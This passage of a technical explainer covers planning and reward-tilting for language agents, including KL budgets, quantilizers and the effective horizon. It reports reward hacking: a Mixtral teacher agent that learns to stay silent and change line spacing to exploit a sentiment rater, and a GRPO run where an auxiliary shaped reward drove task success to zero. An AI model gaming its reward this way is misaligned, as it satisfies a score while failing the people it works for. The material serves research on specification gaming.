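| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

On CWQ, simple lookahead gains 6.7 points over single-step choice, while FLARE gains 12. Simple lookahead uses the same local score as the single-step agent, only added up over two steps, so its gain is fairly clean evidence that later consequences matter. FLARE's other 5.3 points are harder to interpret because it both searches more widely and judges routes differently.

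Planning also made up for smaller model size. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored higher with FLARE than GPT-4o did with single-step choice in five of the six combinations of dataset and framework. In the sixth, it was 0.1 points behind.

Despite the averages, lookahead scored slightly below beam search for all four models on GrailQA with Think-on-Graph. The framework can also matter more than the planning method. FLARE raised the small Llama model's CWQ score from 46.9% to 58.1% in Think-on-Graph, but switching to Plan-on-Graph with single-step choice raised it to 65.8%.

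Wang and colleagues also measured how often each method's first move was a trap. They counted a move as a trap if it ranked near the top by local score but cut off the answer or made the route much longer, while another available move kept a good route open. They recorded when the agent first left every optimal route and how often it still reached the answer afterward.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
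|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap at first move | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovery after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into more traps than single-step choice, which fits the proof that a wider search can fill up with decoys. But beam search also answered more questions correctly, so first-move traps cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy. Even FLARE failed to recover from about 70% of its first errors.

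The trap rates are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. An agent that enters a trap 55.6% of the time and recovers from 5.4% of its errors should answer at most about 47% of questions correctly. But single-step choice averaged 64% across the three datasets, even with the smallest model and the weaker framework. The trap rates may come from a harder set of questions, or the models may have answered some questions from memory, since chain-of-thought prompting alone scores 38.8% on CWQ and 62.2% on WebQSP. The rates are therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how common traps are.

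The researchers also read 50 failed runs for each method and dataset. With single-step choice and beam search, most failures came from an early move that looked good but ruined the route. With FLARE, a larger share of failures came from looping and stopping too soon.

More planning takes more computation. With the small Llama model, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average. Single-step choice hardly improved when Wang and colleagues allowed it more tokens, while FLARE kept improving over the range they tested. Other kinds of tree search do not always scale this well. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), a standard search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero stopped improving on school mathematics problems and then got worse as its token budget grew. A version that allocated its simulations differently kept improving.

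### Household tasks, and an agent trained to plan

The single-step agent in the knowledge-graph experiments is greedy because it must take the move with the highest local score. The experiments therefore show that greedy scoring hurts performance, but not that a language model reasoning freely is greedy. ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, is a better test of whether such a model is greedy. An agent might have to use typed commands to find an apple, heat it and put it in a bin. Some actions that look sensible lead to dead ends that the agent cannot undo.

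Wang and colleagues ran 200 of these tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Their baseline was ReAct, a common method in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result. They also tested Reflexion, which adds written lessons from earlier failures. Their comparison includes an RL-trained agent that thinks before it acts.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.3% |
| Reflexion | 64.2% |
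| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search | 73.5% |
| RL-trained agent that thinks | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

FLARE scored 16.5 points higher than plain ReAct but only 0.4 points higher than the trained agent, a difference of less than one task in 200. Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, and describe RL on long-horizon goals as a way to build planning into the model's parameters. They still conclude that coherent behaviour over long episodes requires explicit planning while the agent runs, but the near-tie counts against that conclusion.

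Later training results strengthen the objection. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a reward only for completing the task. Their agent completed 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for ordinary GRPO training and 14.8% for the untrained model. It reasons before each action but runs no search. Its 18-point lead over FLARE is only a rough comparison, because Wang and colleagues may have used different test tasks.

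Training can produce this result by crediting early actions for what they make possible. Du and colleagues sample several short openings from the same situation, then have the agent try to finish the task several times from the end of each one. An opening gets more credit if more of these attempts succeed. Training starts near the end of known successful runs, where the problem is easier, and gradually moves back to the beginning. The trained agent still chooses one action at a time, but its training signal included later success.

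### Whether the score really ignores the future

The propositions apply only when the local score is uninformative or misleading about later reward. Wang and colleagues apply them to language agents by modelling step-by-step reasoning as greedy choice on such a score, an assumption the proofs do not establish. If a model takes later consequences into account before it compares its options, its preferences are not local in the required sense.

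One way to check the assumption is to look inside a model for information about the future. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this with three open models, Qwen2.5 in two sizes and GPT-OSS-20B, on two tasks. One task is to cross a five-by-five grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. The other, WebShop, is to shop on a simulated website for a product that matches a description.

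The researchers trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activations which action would work out better. On the grid, they judged each move by the remaining distance to the goal on the map the agent had discovered so far. In the shop, they judged each product link by continuing from it 40 times and averaging the results.

On the grid, the probe for the smaller Qwen model identified the best move in 98% of situations, but the model chose it in 41%. The probe was right and the model wrong in 34% to 58% of grid situations, depending on the model, and in 40% to 44% of shopping comparisons. The reverse happened in less than 2% of grid situations and in 8% to 13% of shopping comparisons.

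The probe learned from the correct answers, so its success does not prove that the models calculate each action's value themselves. But the information was present, and when Luo and colleagues used the probe to decide how to adjust the larger Qwen model's activations, the model's average shopping reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

This partly supports Wang and colleagues, because the models often chose as badly as a greedy agent might. But the models also had relevant information about later outcomes that they did not reliably act on, so a better way of reading out their preferences could help even without a search through simulated futures. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a board game, where written-out lookahead had little effect on the moves that models chose.

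### Better models and better prompts

The language models in the FLARE experiments date from 2024 and are several generations old by late 2026. Even among models of that period, the choice of model made a large difference to step-by-step agents. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) found that ReAct completed 53.0% of 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 85.1% with GPT-4o. That 32-point gain is about twice what FLARE added to GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues argue from their knowledge-graph results that stronger reasoning alone cannot make up for missing planning, but on ALFWorld a stronger model made up for a great deal of it.

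Changing the prompt also helped. Kim and colleagues found that ReAct agents often lost track of their situation, such as by returning to a cabinet they had already searched. They asked the model to reflect on its current state in relation to the goal before each action, instead of just thinking about what to do next. This raised GPT-4o to 93.3% and GPT-4o-mini to 66.4%. The new prompt doesn't have the model simulate the future, so some of ReAct's apparent short-sightedness may be poor tracking of its current state.

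Newer models still benefit from planning aids. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), ReAct completed 61% of ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, and the paper's graph-based planner completed 97%. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports a larger gap for the small model Gemma 4, where ReAct completed 20.1% and a method based on predicted future paths completed 65.7%.

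The Gemma result may be weaker evidence about foresight than it seems. With ReAct, the model completed 95.8% of the simplest tasks, which involve picking up an object and putting it somewhere. It completed none of the tasks that required cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object, even with five attempts. Failing whole categories could come from trouble with particular commands rather than a lack of foresight. Added machinery can also hurt performance, as when one rival method in the same comparison lowered the score of another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 14.9% to 6.7%.

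ReAct's score on the same benchmark ranges from about 15% to 85%, depending on the model and setup. FLARE's gains are good evidence that lookahead helped the models Wang and colleagues tested, but the size of those gains is a poor guide to how much lookahead would help a frontier agent in late 2026.

### What survives for tilted agents

The core mathematical argument does not depend on which model an agent uses. Ranking actions by a score that leaves out later reward can select an action whose return is arbitrarily far below that of the best one, and ranking more candidates by the same score does not necessarily help. The agent needs information about the future, which can come from a base policy trained on whole episodes, a score that estimates later reward, or a search at run time.

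The proofs about greedy agents also overstate the loss from tilting at moderate strength. Tilting leaves some of the base policy's probability on the good option, which a greedy agent drops completely. If the immediate rewards at a step differ by at most R, tilting multiplies each option's probability by at least exp(−R/β), which is about 0.37 when R = 1 and β = 1. In an episode with one such choice and no negative rewards, the agent keeps at least that fraction of the base policy's expected return, however large the delayed reward is.

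This protection weakens quickly when success depends on a series of choices. In the parser example, tilting at β = 1 lowers the chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 27%. If a large reward required that choice at ten such steps in a row, the chance of earning it would fall from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500,000.

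## How small tilts add up over many steps

A tilt compounds over many steps, whether its direction is right or wrong. A change too slight to notice in any single choice can produce results by the end of a long episode that the base policy would almost never reach.

### A thousand slightly better choices

KL divergences add up over an episode. The probability of an episode is a product with one factor for each choice, so when we compare the steered agent with the base policy, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term for each choice. Averaging over the steered agent's episodes gives the chain rule:

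KL(whole episode) = expected sum of the KL divergences at each step

As before, the environment's probabilities cancel out. The sum is an expectation over the situations that the steered agent reaches, because a tilt can add more to it in some situations than in others.

Suppose a coding agent rewrites 1,000 unrelated functions. Each rewrite either saves a millisecond, for a reward of 1, or adds one, for a reward of −1, and the base policy is equally likely to do either. The return is then a random walk with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 32.

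A gentle tilt, with β ≈ 4.9, raises the chance of a good rewrite from 50% to 60%. The tilted agent then diverges from the base policy by 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats per step. It would be hard to tell the two apart after watching a dozen rewrites. But after 1,000 steps, the total divergence is about 20 nats and the average return is +200, more than six standard deviations above the base policy's average.

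| Steps | Average return when tilted | Total KL (nats) | Standard deviations above base | Base policy's chance of doing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 38% |
| 100 | +20 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | +200 | 20 | 6.3 | 1 in 7 billion |
| 10,000 | +2,000 | 201 | 20 | about 1 in 10⁸⁹ |

The gain from tilting grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the base policy's random variation grows only with the square root of that number. This is why the same weak tilt looks negligible next to that variation after ten steps but very large after a thousand.

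Spreading the effort evenly also keeps the total KL divergence low. For small tilts, the divergence grows with the square of the change in probability, so many small changes add up to less divergence than a few large ones with the same average gain. An agent could also average +200 by guaranteeing that 200 of the rewrites are good and leaving the other 800 to chance, but this would require 139 nats instead of 20. The even tilt comes very close to the √(2K) limit that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived.

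Immediate-reward tilting and whole-episode tilting are identical here because the return is a sum of per-step rewards and no choice affects the options, probabilities or rewards at later steps. Each function still to be rewritten adds about 0.10 to the soft value, regardless of how the earlier rewrites went. The soft value is therefore the same after a good rewrite as after a bad one, so it cancels when the tilted probabilities are normalized.

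Yang (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, analyses text generation under the same two conditions, a model with no memory of earlier tokens and a reward that is summed over tokens. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions may not reflect complex real-world cases. An agent that labels unrelated support tickets comes close to meeting them, but one that writes a program does not, because each edit changes the code that the next edit starts from.

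### When a choice affects later rewards

Balasundaram and Rameshwar replace the memoryless model with a Markov chain, in which the probabilities and rewards at each step depend on the current state. In this model, tilting over the whole episode multiplies each option's immediate-reward weight by a factor h, the soft-value correction exp(V/β) in another notation.

Small tilts still compound after this change. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the base policy's chance of reaching an unusually high average reward shrinks exponentially as the episode lengthens, at a rate equal to the smallest KL divergence per step that would make that average typical. A small, well-chosen tilt at every step can therefore still lead to an outcome that is very rare under the base policy, but choosing the tilt now requires taking later states into account.

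Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 2 at every step that it starts with tidy code. At each step, it either takes a shortcut, which earns 1 more immediately but leaves the code messy for the next step, or works carefully, which earns nothing extra and leaves the code tidy. The base policy chooses each option half the time, and β = 1.

Under immediate-reward tilting, the shortcut scores 1 and careful work scores 0, so the agent takes the shortcut 73% of the time. The exact rule adds the 2 that tidy code will earn at the next step, which raises careful work's score to 2, and the agent works carefully 73% of the time. The only exception is the last step, when tidiness no longer matters and the exact rule also favours the shortcut. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove a general version of this pattern, in which the tilted probabilities settle into a fixed rule when the end of the episode is far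 away.

Over 100 steps that begin with tidy code, the results are:

| Policy | Total KL (nats) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 151 |
| Immediate-reward tilting | 11 | 128 |
| Whole-episode tilting | 11 | 174 |

Both tilts move the agent equally far from its base policy, but immediate-reward tilting moves it toward lower scores. The base policy would score 174 or higher in about one in 400,000 episodes, and 128 or lower equally rarely. An agent could also diverge from its base policy by the same number of nats by entering the parser trap a hundred times.

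### Picking the best of four at every step

The effect of best-of-n also adds up when a program applies it step by step. The program draws n candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the total KL divergence is at most the expected number of stretches times (log n − (n − 1)/n).

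With four candidates per step, this limit is 0.636 nats per step, or 31.8 nats over 50 steps. A single best-of-n choice among complete episodes needs n to be about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to have the same limit. The stepwise program draws 200 candidate steps, which is as much text as four complete episodes.

These are upper limits, and the actual divergence can be much smaller. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other, where the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large n is. With n = 4, the program gets the better outcome 15 times out of 16, and the divergence is 0.46 nats. Over fifty such steps, the total is 23 nats, compared with the upper limit of 31.8.

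Even so, the effect is very large. The stepwise program averages 46.9 good outcomes out of 50, while the base policy reaches 47 or more about once in 54 billion episodes. Drawing four complete episodes and keeping the best would take the same amount of sampling but average only about 29 good outcomes. Choosing at every step does better because it can combine the best parts of different candidates instead of having to keep one episode whole.

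This advantage depends on being able to score unfinished work. The limit that Beirami and colleagues prove holds for any such score, even a misleading one, so we can't infer from it whether the final result improves.

*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) presents a practical system that chooses this way at each reasoning step. A small language model generates several possible next steps in a solution, and a process reward model, trained to score partial solutions, rates them. The system adjusts these scores to mimic the proposals of a larger model, then picks one step at random, giving higher-scoring steps exponentially more weight. If the chosen step scores too low, the larger model generates replacements.

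On mathematics and science benchmarks, this method was more accurate than choosing the same way with the small model alone. In some settings it was also more accurate than choosing that way with the larger model, and it reduced the time per answer by up to 28%.

Approximation errors also add up under the chain rule. Geuter and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, their method comes within any desired KL divergence of the exact tilt. But an error of 0.05 nats at each of 40 reasoning steps can reach 2 nats over the whole solution.

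### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a way to pursue a goal while limiting unfamiliar behaviour. A quantilizer ranks its options by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked options that make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses at random from the best tenth of what the base policy would do.

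*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a proof that quantilization makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as before. If some options have a hidden cost, the expected cost therefore rises by at most the same factor. The limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01, according to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work.

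A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare disasters than a limit on how much any action's probability can grow. With q = 0.5, a quantilizer at most doubles the probability of any action, and its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most 0.69 nats. A different policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to nearly 7%.

The quantilizer's protection also weakens if it makes a new choice at every step, because the per-step factors multiply. Over T steps, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of (1/q)^T, which is about a million for q = 0.5 and 20 steps. Suppose an agent has two equally likely options at each of 20 steps, and one sequence of choices deletes a database. The base policy deletes it in about one in a million episodes. If every choice in that sequence has the higher score, the stepwise quantilizer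 deletes it in every episode.

The MIRI announcement mentions this weakness, noting Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A developer could set q closer to 1 to compensate, but the agent could then optimize very little. To keep the overall factor below 10 over 20 steps, the agent could discard only about 11% of the base policy's probability at each step.

Another solution is to apply the quantilizer once, to complete policies or episodes, so that the factor stays at 1/q however long the episode is. Carey tested an approximate version on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each task, the agent's score differed from the true goal. The hopping robot's score, for instance, rewarded leaning forward. Carey ranked recorded human episodes by this flawed score and trained a network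 to imitate the highest-ranked ones.

On all three tasks, ordinary RL earned a high score but did badly on the true goal, where the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of all the human episodes on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. A shortage of data may be part of the difficulty, since the best 1% of the 3,835 hopping episodes is only 38 episodes. A rare, excellent strategy for a long task might not appear in the recordings.

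Quantilal control adapts the idea to sequential decisions without treating a complete policy as a single option. It limits how often the agent visits each situation. Every situation has an unknown penalty, and the only assumption is that the penalties average no more than 1 under the base policy. The method looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result when the penalties are as unfavourable as possible. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the situation whose frequency has increased by the largest factor, so the policy maximizes:

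expected reward − η × (largest ratio of new visiting frequency to old)

The parameter η sets the level of caution. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time editing a live database and the new policy spends 5%, the ratio is at least 50. In the 20-step example, reaching the deleted database every time would produce a ratio of about a million, so the agent would avoid it unless the reward were enormous. A stepwise quantilizer doesn't detect this large ratio because the base policy makes each individual choice half the time.

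If an environment has a known, finite list of situations, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Language agents have no such list, and a developer would have to estimate visit frequencies for situations that the base policy almost never reaches. The method also penalizes situations, so if the harm depends on a particular history of actions, the description of the situation must include that history.

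### A small budget can buy a large change

These limits are all relative to the base policy, so they are only as reassuring as that policy is. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the base policy is an imitator, trained to predict what trusted people would do.

An agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people the imitator learned from. Suppose those people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because its data don't completely rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

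The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave. It initially gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. No real computer can carry out this method, called Solomonoff induction.

Suppose something happens that has no precedent in the data. One hypothesis is that the people will carry on as usual. Another is that they behave normally until this event and pursue maximum reward afterwards. Both fit the data equally well, but the second needs a longer program, with extra code to recognize the event, specify the goal and search for a good plan. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the imitator gives the second hypothesis at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

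An RL agent can therefore wait for such an event and then act as the second hypothesis predicts. The switch costs about Δ bits of KL divergence at most, and this covers the whole remaining episode. If Δ were 30, for instance, the cost would be 21 nats, about the same as the thousand slightly tilted rewrites. (A program that searches for good plans would probably need more than 30 bits, but the cost would still not grow with the length of the episode.)

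The total stays fixed because the imitator adapts to the agent's past behaviour. After the agent has behaved strangely a few times, the imitator assigns a higher probability to more of the same, so further strange behaviour adds almost nothing to the total. In the random walk, every step adds 0.02 nats, whereas here nearly all of the total comes at the start. The average per step could be the same in both cases, but the agent here ends up following a completely different policy.

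More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, so the next unprecedented event takes more code to describe and the switch incurs a larger penalty. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that code grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to a person's life, in which simple new experiences become rarer with age but never run out.

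Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, is a worse limit. With that limit, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximize its flawed reward, even when the base policy perfectly copies the trusted people. They don't conclude that KL divergence is a bad choice.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the ordinary Mixtral model played the student. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

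The base policy was also Mixtral. The researchers built the agent so that its KL divergence over a whole episode could not exceed 10 or 20 nats, depending on the setting. Even 20 nats comes to less than 0.08 nats per token of transcript.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the rating model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Short turns also let more replies, and so more rewards, fit into the transcript, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to add a few more. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral's own predictions favoured continued silence. A budget of 10 nats was not enough for the full strategy, but the teacher used almost all of it to move in the same direction.

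A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough for an agent to switch to behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly responded to students with silence in even that small a share of the training conversations. If they are right, the agent was much further from the human teachers than from the model that imitated them.

Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Silent turns remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A developer who checked only the per-token average would conclude that the agent had moved closer to its base policy. The researchers advise developers to track the total divergence instead.

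In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's conversations over the 20-nat teacher agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. The more heavily optimized agent earned a higher reward but did worse in these comparisons.

### What carries over to real agents

The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. According to the theory, policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are easy for the agent to adopt because they are simple to describe. Silence is simple, but for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that Mixtral and their training process were too weak to show the full predicted failure. The exploit would also have been easy to prevent by having the rating model give empty replies a score of zero.

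The switch to unusual behaviour after only a small tilt is more likely to carry over to language models. They tend to continue whatever pattern is already in their context, so unusual behaviour becomes more probable under the base policy once it has started, even if the model isn't an ideal Bayesian. The repetition that Zhang, Lu and colleagues found in power sampling has a similar cause.

Longer episodes increase the risk. Suppose starting an unusual strategy adds 20 nats of KL divergence, continuing it adds none, and the strategy earns an extra 0.1 reward per step. With β = 1, an agent that maximizes its return minus the KL penalty gains from switching once more than 200 steps remain. Cohen and colleagues had a similar problem with the usual fixed penalty per token. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough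 to do so prevented the agent from learning anything, so they used a fixed budget instead.

A fixed budget for total divergence is hard to set for a long task. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. A budget of 20 nats for the same episode would allow an average of only 0.0002 nats per token, which might rule out most of the useful changes along with the harmful ones.

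Cohen and colleagues suggest changing the base policy instead. Their imitator considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. It uses the leftover probability to ask for help. If the true model is among those it considers, an agent that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator also stays within that divergence of the people. They do not yet have a practical way to build this imitator.

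A myopic score offers a separate kind of protection. The silent teacher was trained on the return of the whole conversation, so it could give up a lot of reward at the start to get more later. Immediate-reward tilting doesn't take later rewards into account. If the rewards at a step differ by at most 1 and β = 1, tilting multiplies the probability of any option by at most e ≈ 2.7. An opening move that the base policy makes once in 22,000 episodes would therefore occur at most about once in 8,000, no matter how much reward it led to later.

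The agent could still drift into the same strategy through many small moves if each one brought some immediate reward. But silence was attractive partly because it left room for more turns, and scoring each turn separately would leave out that benefit. Adding an estimate of later reward to the score would include it, and could make the first move worthwhile despite the immediate loss of reward.

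## Tilting on learned estimates of future reward

A one-step tilt is not myopic if its score includes the later reward each option is likely to lead to. The standard score of this kind in RL is the Q-value, the expected return from taking an action now and following a stated policy afterwards. A coding agent that tilts on Q-values still picks one edit at a time, but an edit that makes no tests pass now and leads to ten passing tests later scores about 10 instead of 0.

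### Which policy comes afterwards

A Q-value depends on what the agent is assumed to do after the current action. The base policy's Q-value assumes that the agent takes this one action and then follows the base policy. A developer can estimate it by letting the base policy finish the task many times from that point and averaging the returns. The optimal Q-value assumes that the agent makes the best possible choice at every later step.

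Exact whole-episode tilting needs the soft value, which lies between these two because it assumes the agent will keep tilting with the same β.

A combination lock shows how much the difference can matter. The agent sets ten switches in order, each to the left or right. One combination opens the lock and earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the others earn nothing. The base policy sets each switch at random, and β = 0.1.

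| Rule | Score advantage of the correct first choice | Chance of a correct first choice | Chance of opening the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | none | 50% | 0.1% |
| Immediate-reward tilting | 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Tilting on the base policy's Q-value | 0.002 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| Tilting on the soft value | 0.38 | 97.8% | 96% |
| Tilting on the optimal Q-value | 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
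| Always taking the highest base-policy Q-value | 0.002 | 100% | 100% |

The base policy succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. Tilting on immediate reward corrects only the last switch, because no earlier choice brings a reward, so it doubles the success rate to one in 512.

Tilting on the base policy's Q-value does better, but it starts to help late. After a correct first choice, the base policy would open the lock once in 512 attempts, so that choice has a Q-value of only 0.002. This is so small compared with β that the tilt barely changes the probability of the correct setting. The Q-value doubles with each correct choice. By the seventh switch it is 1/8, which makes the correct setting 78% likely, and the last two switches are nearly certain to be set correctly, but most attempts have already failed before the seventh switch.

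The exact tilt multiplies the probability of the correct combination by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. That outweighs the 1,023 wrong combinations put together, so the correct combination has a probability of 96% after rescaling. When the tilt is applied step by step, the soft value is already 0.38 after one correct choice because it is calculated as if the agent will keep choosing well.

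An agent that always takes the action with the highest base-policy Q-value opens the lock every time, because its choice depends only on the order of the scores, and 0.002 is greater than 0. The base policy's Q-values rank the options perfectly here, but they are too small for a tilt of this strength to be effective. With a gentler tilt, at β = 1, the two tilting methods perform almost equally, but both rarely succeed. Tilting on the base policy's Q-value opens the lock 0.23% of the time, and the exact tilt opens it 0.27% of the time.

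### Policy improvement and reward shaping

Tilting on the base policy's exact Q-values never lowers the expected return, whatever the value of β. When tilting on immediate reward, the effect of a small tilt depends on the covariance between immediate reward and return, which can be negative. When the score is the expected return itself, this covariance becomes a variance, so it is always at least zero.

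The argument for one choice extends to the whole episode. If the agent tilts its first choice and then reverts to the base policy, its expected return is at least as high as under the base policy alone. Tilting the second choice as well cannot lower the return, and neither can tilting any later one. This result is called policy improvement. It rules out traps like the parser example, where the better option also has the higher Q-value.

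A developer can also repeat the procedure by treating the tilted policy as a new base policy, computing its Q-values and tilting again. In the lock, the first round raises success from 0.1% to 1.9%, the second to 32% and the third to over 99%. Each round makes the agent more likely to choose correctly at later steps, which raises the value of choosing correctly at earlier ones. RL training does something similar over many updates.

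Reward shaping puts the same information into the rewards. The developer picks a function Φ that gives every situation a number, and adds its change to each reward:

shaped reward = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is zero whenever an episode ends, these additions sum to the same amount for every episode from the same starting point, so the ranking of episodes does not change, but the immediate rewards can now reflect the future. In the lock, if Φ is the base policy's chance of success, the ten correct choices earn about 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.5. Tilting on these shaped immediate rewards is the same as tilting on the base policy's Q-values. If Φ is instead the soft value, tilting on the shaped immediate rewards is the exact rule.

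Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a training run may still fail to find that policy. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports such a failure with GRPO on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, received a shaped reward for predicting their next observation. In every run, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to zero and episodes lasted until the step limit.

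### What noise does to the lock

In practice, Q-values are estimates. Suppose a developer estimates them by running the base policy 100 times after each option, and the agent takes the option with more successes, breaking ties at random. At the first switch, there is an 82% chance that none of the runs succeeds and the agent has to guess. Overall, the lock opens 26% of the time. With 1,000 runs per option, it opens 92% of the time.

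This is an inefficient way to open a lock. With 100 runs per option, it uses 2,000 runs in total, and 2,000 complete attempts by the base policy would have an 86% chance of at least one success. Estimating Q-values is useful mainly when a trained network can apply what it learned on earlier tasks to new ones.

A network also adds its own errors. If each estimate of the base policy's Q-value is off by a random amount, typically 0.01, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate opens the lock only about 20% of the time. The same errors would hardly affect a tilt on the soft value, because the first choice changes the soft value by 0.38. But the soft value is hard to learn from the base policy's runs, since a batch of 100 runs with no success gives an estimate of zero for it too.

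The policy improvement guarantee weakens in the same way. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, choosing the action with the highest estimate can lose up to 2ε at each step. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.01, the bound on the total loss is 2, which is more than the lock's entire reward.

### How often one step is enough

In many video games, the Q-values of a random policy can lead to perfect play. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) collected 155 environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 gridworlds. All were deterministic, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps, and a program could list every state and compute exact Q-values.

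The researchers checked whether an agent would play optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q-value under a uniformly random policy. This greedy rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 environments, and the greedy rule was optimal in 80 of them. The rule was also optimal in 24 of the 60 environments where PPO failed.

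If a single step isn't enough, a few steps of exhaustive lookahead before the random play often are. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps required, plus an allowance for how hard the options are to tell apart. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, define it as the smallest value, over all lookahead depths k that lead to optimal play, of:

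k + log_A(1/Δ²)

Here A is the number of actions, and Δ is the smallest gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows exponentially with this quantity instead of with the full length of the episode.

The lock's effective horizon is 10, the full length of its episode. Looking one step ahead is enough with exact values, but the gap at the first switch is 1/512, so the formula gives 1 + 18 = 19. Looking all ten steps ahead widens the gap to 1 and lowers the result to 10. In most of the 155 games, the effective horizon is much shorter than the episode.

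The second paper also tested environments with randomness, where every step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return. Laidlaw and colleagues then built an algorithm that explores at random, fits Q-values with a neural network and looks only a few steps ahead. It did as well as PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, in 85% of the environments where both found an optimal policy, but it never succeeded where both failed.

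These results explain why one-step choice based on rough estimates works more often than the worst-case proofs suggest. They carry over only loosely to language agents, because the games have 3 to 18 actions, while a language agent can write anything and the best action may not be among its candidates. However, a language model's base policy is far better than random on most tasks, so its trial runs succeed more often and differences between its Q-values are easier to detect.

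### Training a scorer for unfinished text

Running the base model hundreds of times for every candidate token would be too slow, so a trained network has to predict the result. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2024) calls this network a prefix scorer. It takes a prompt and an unfinished response and predicts the reward the response will earn if the base model completes it.

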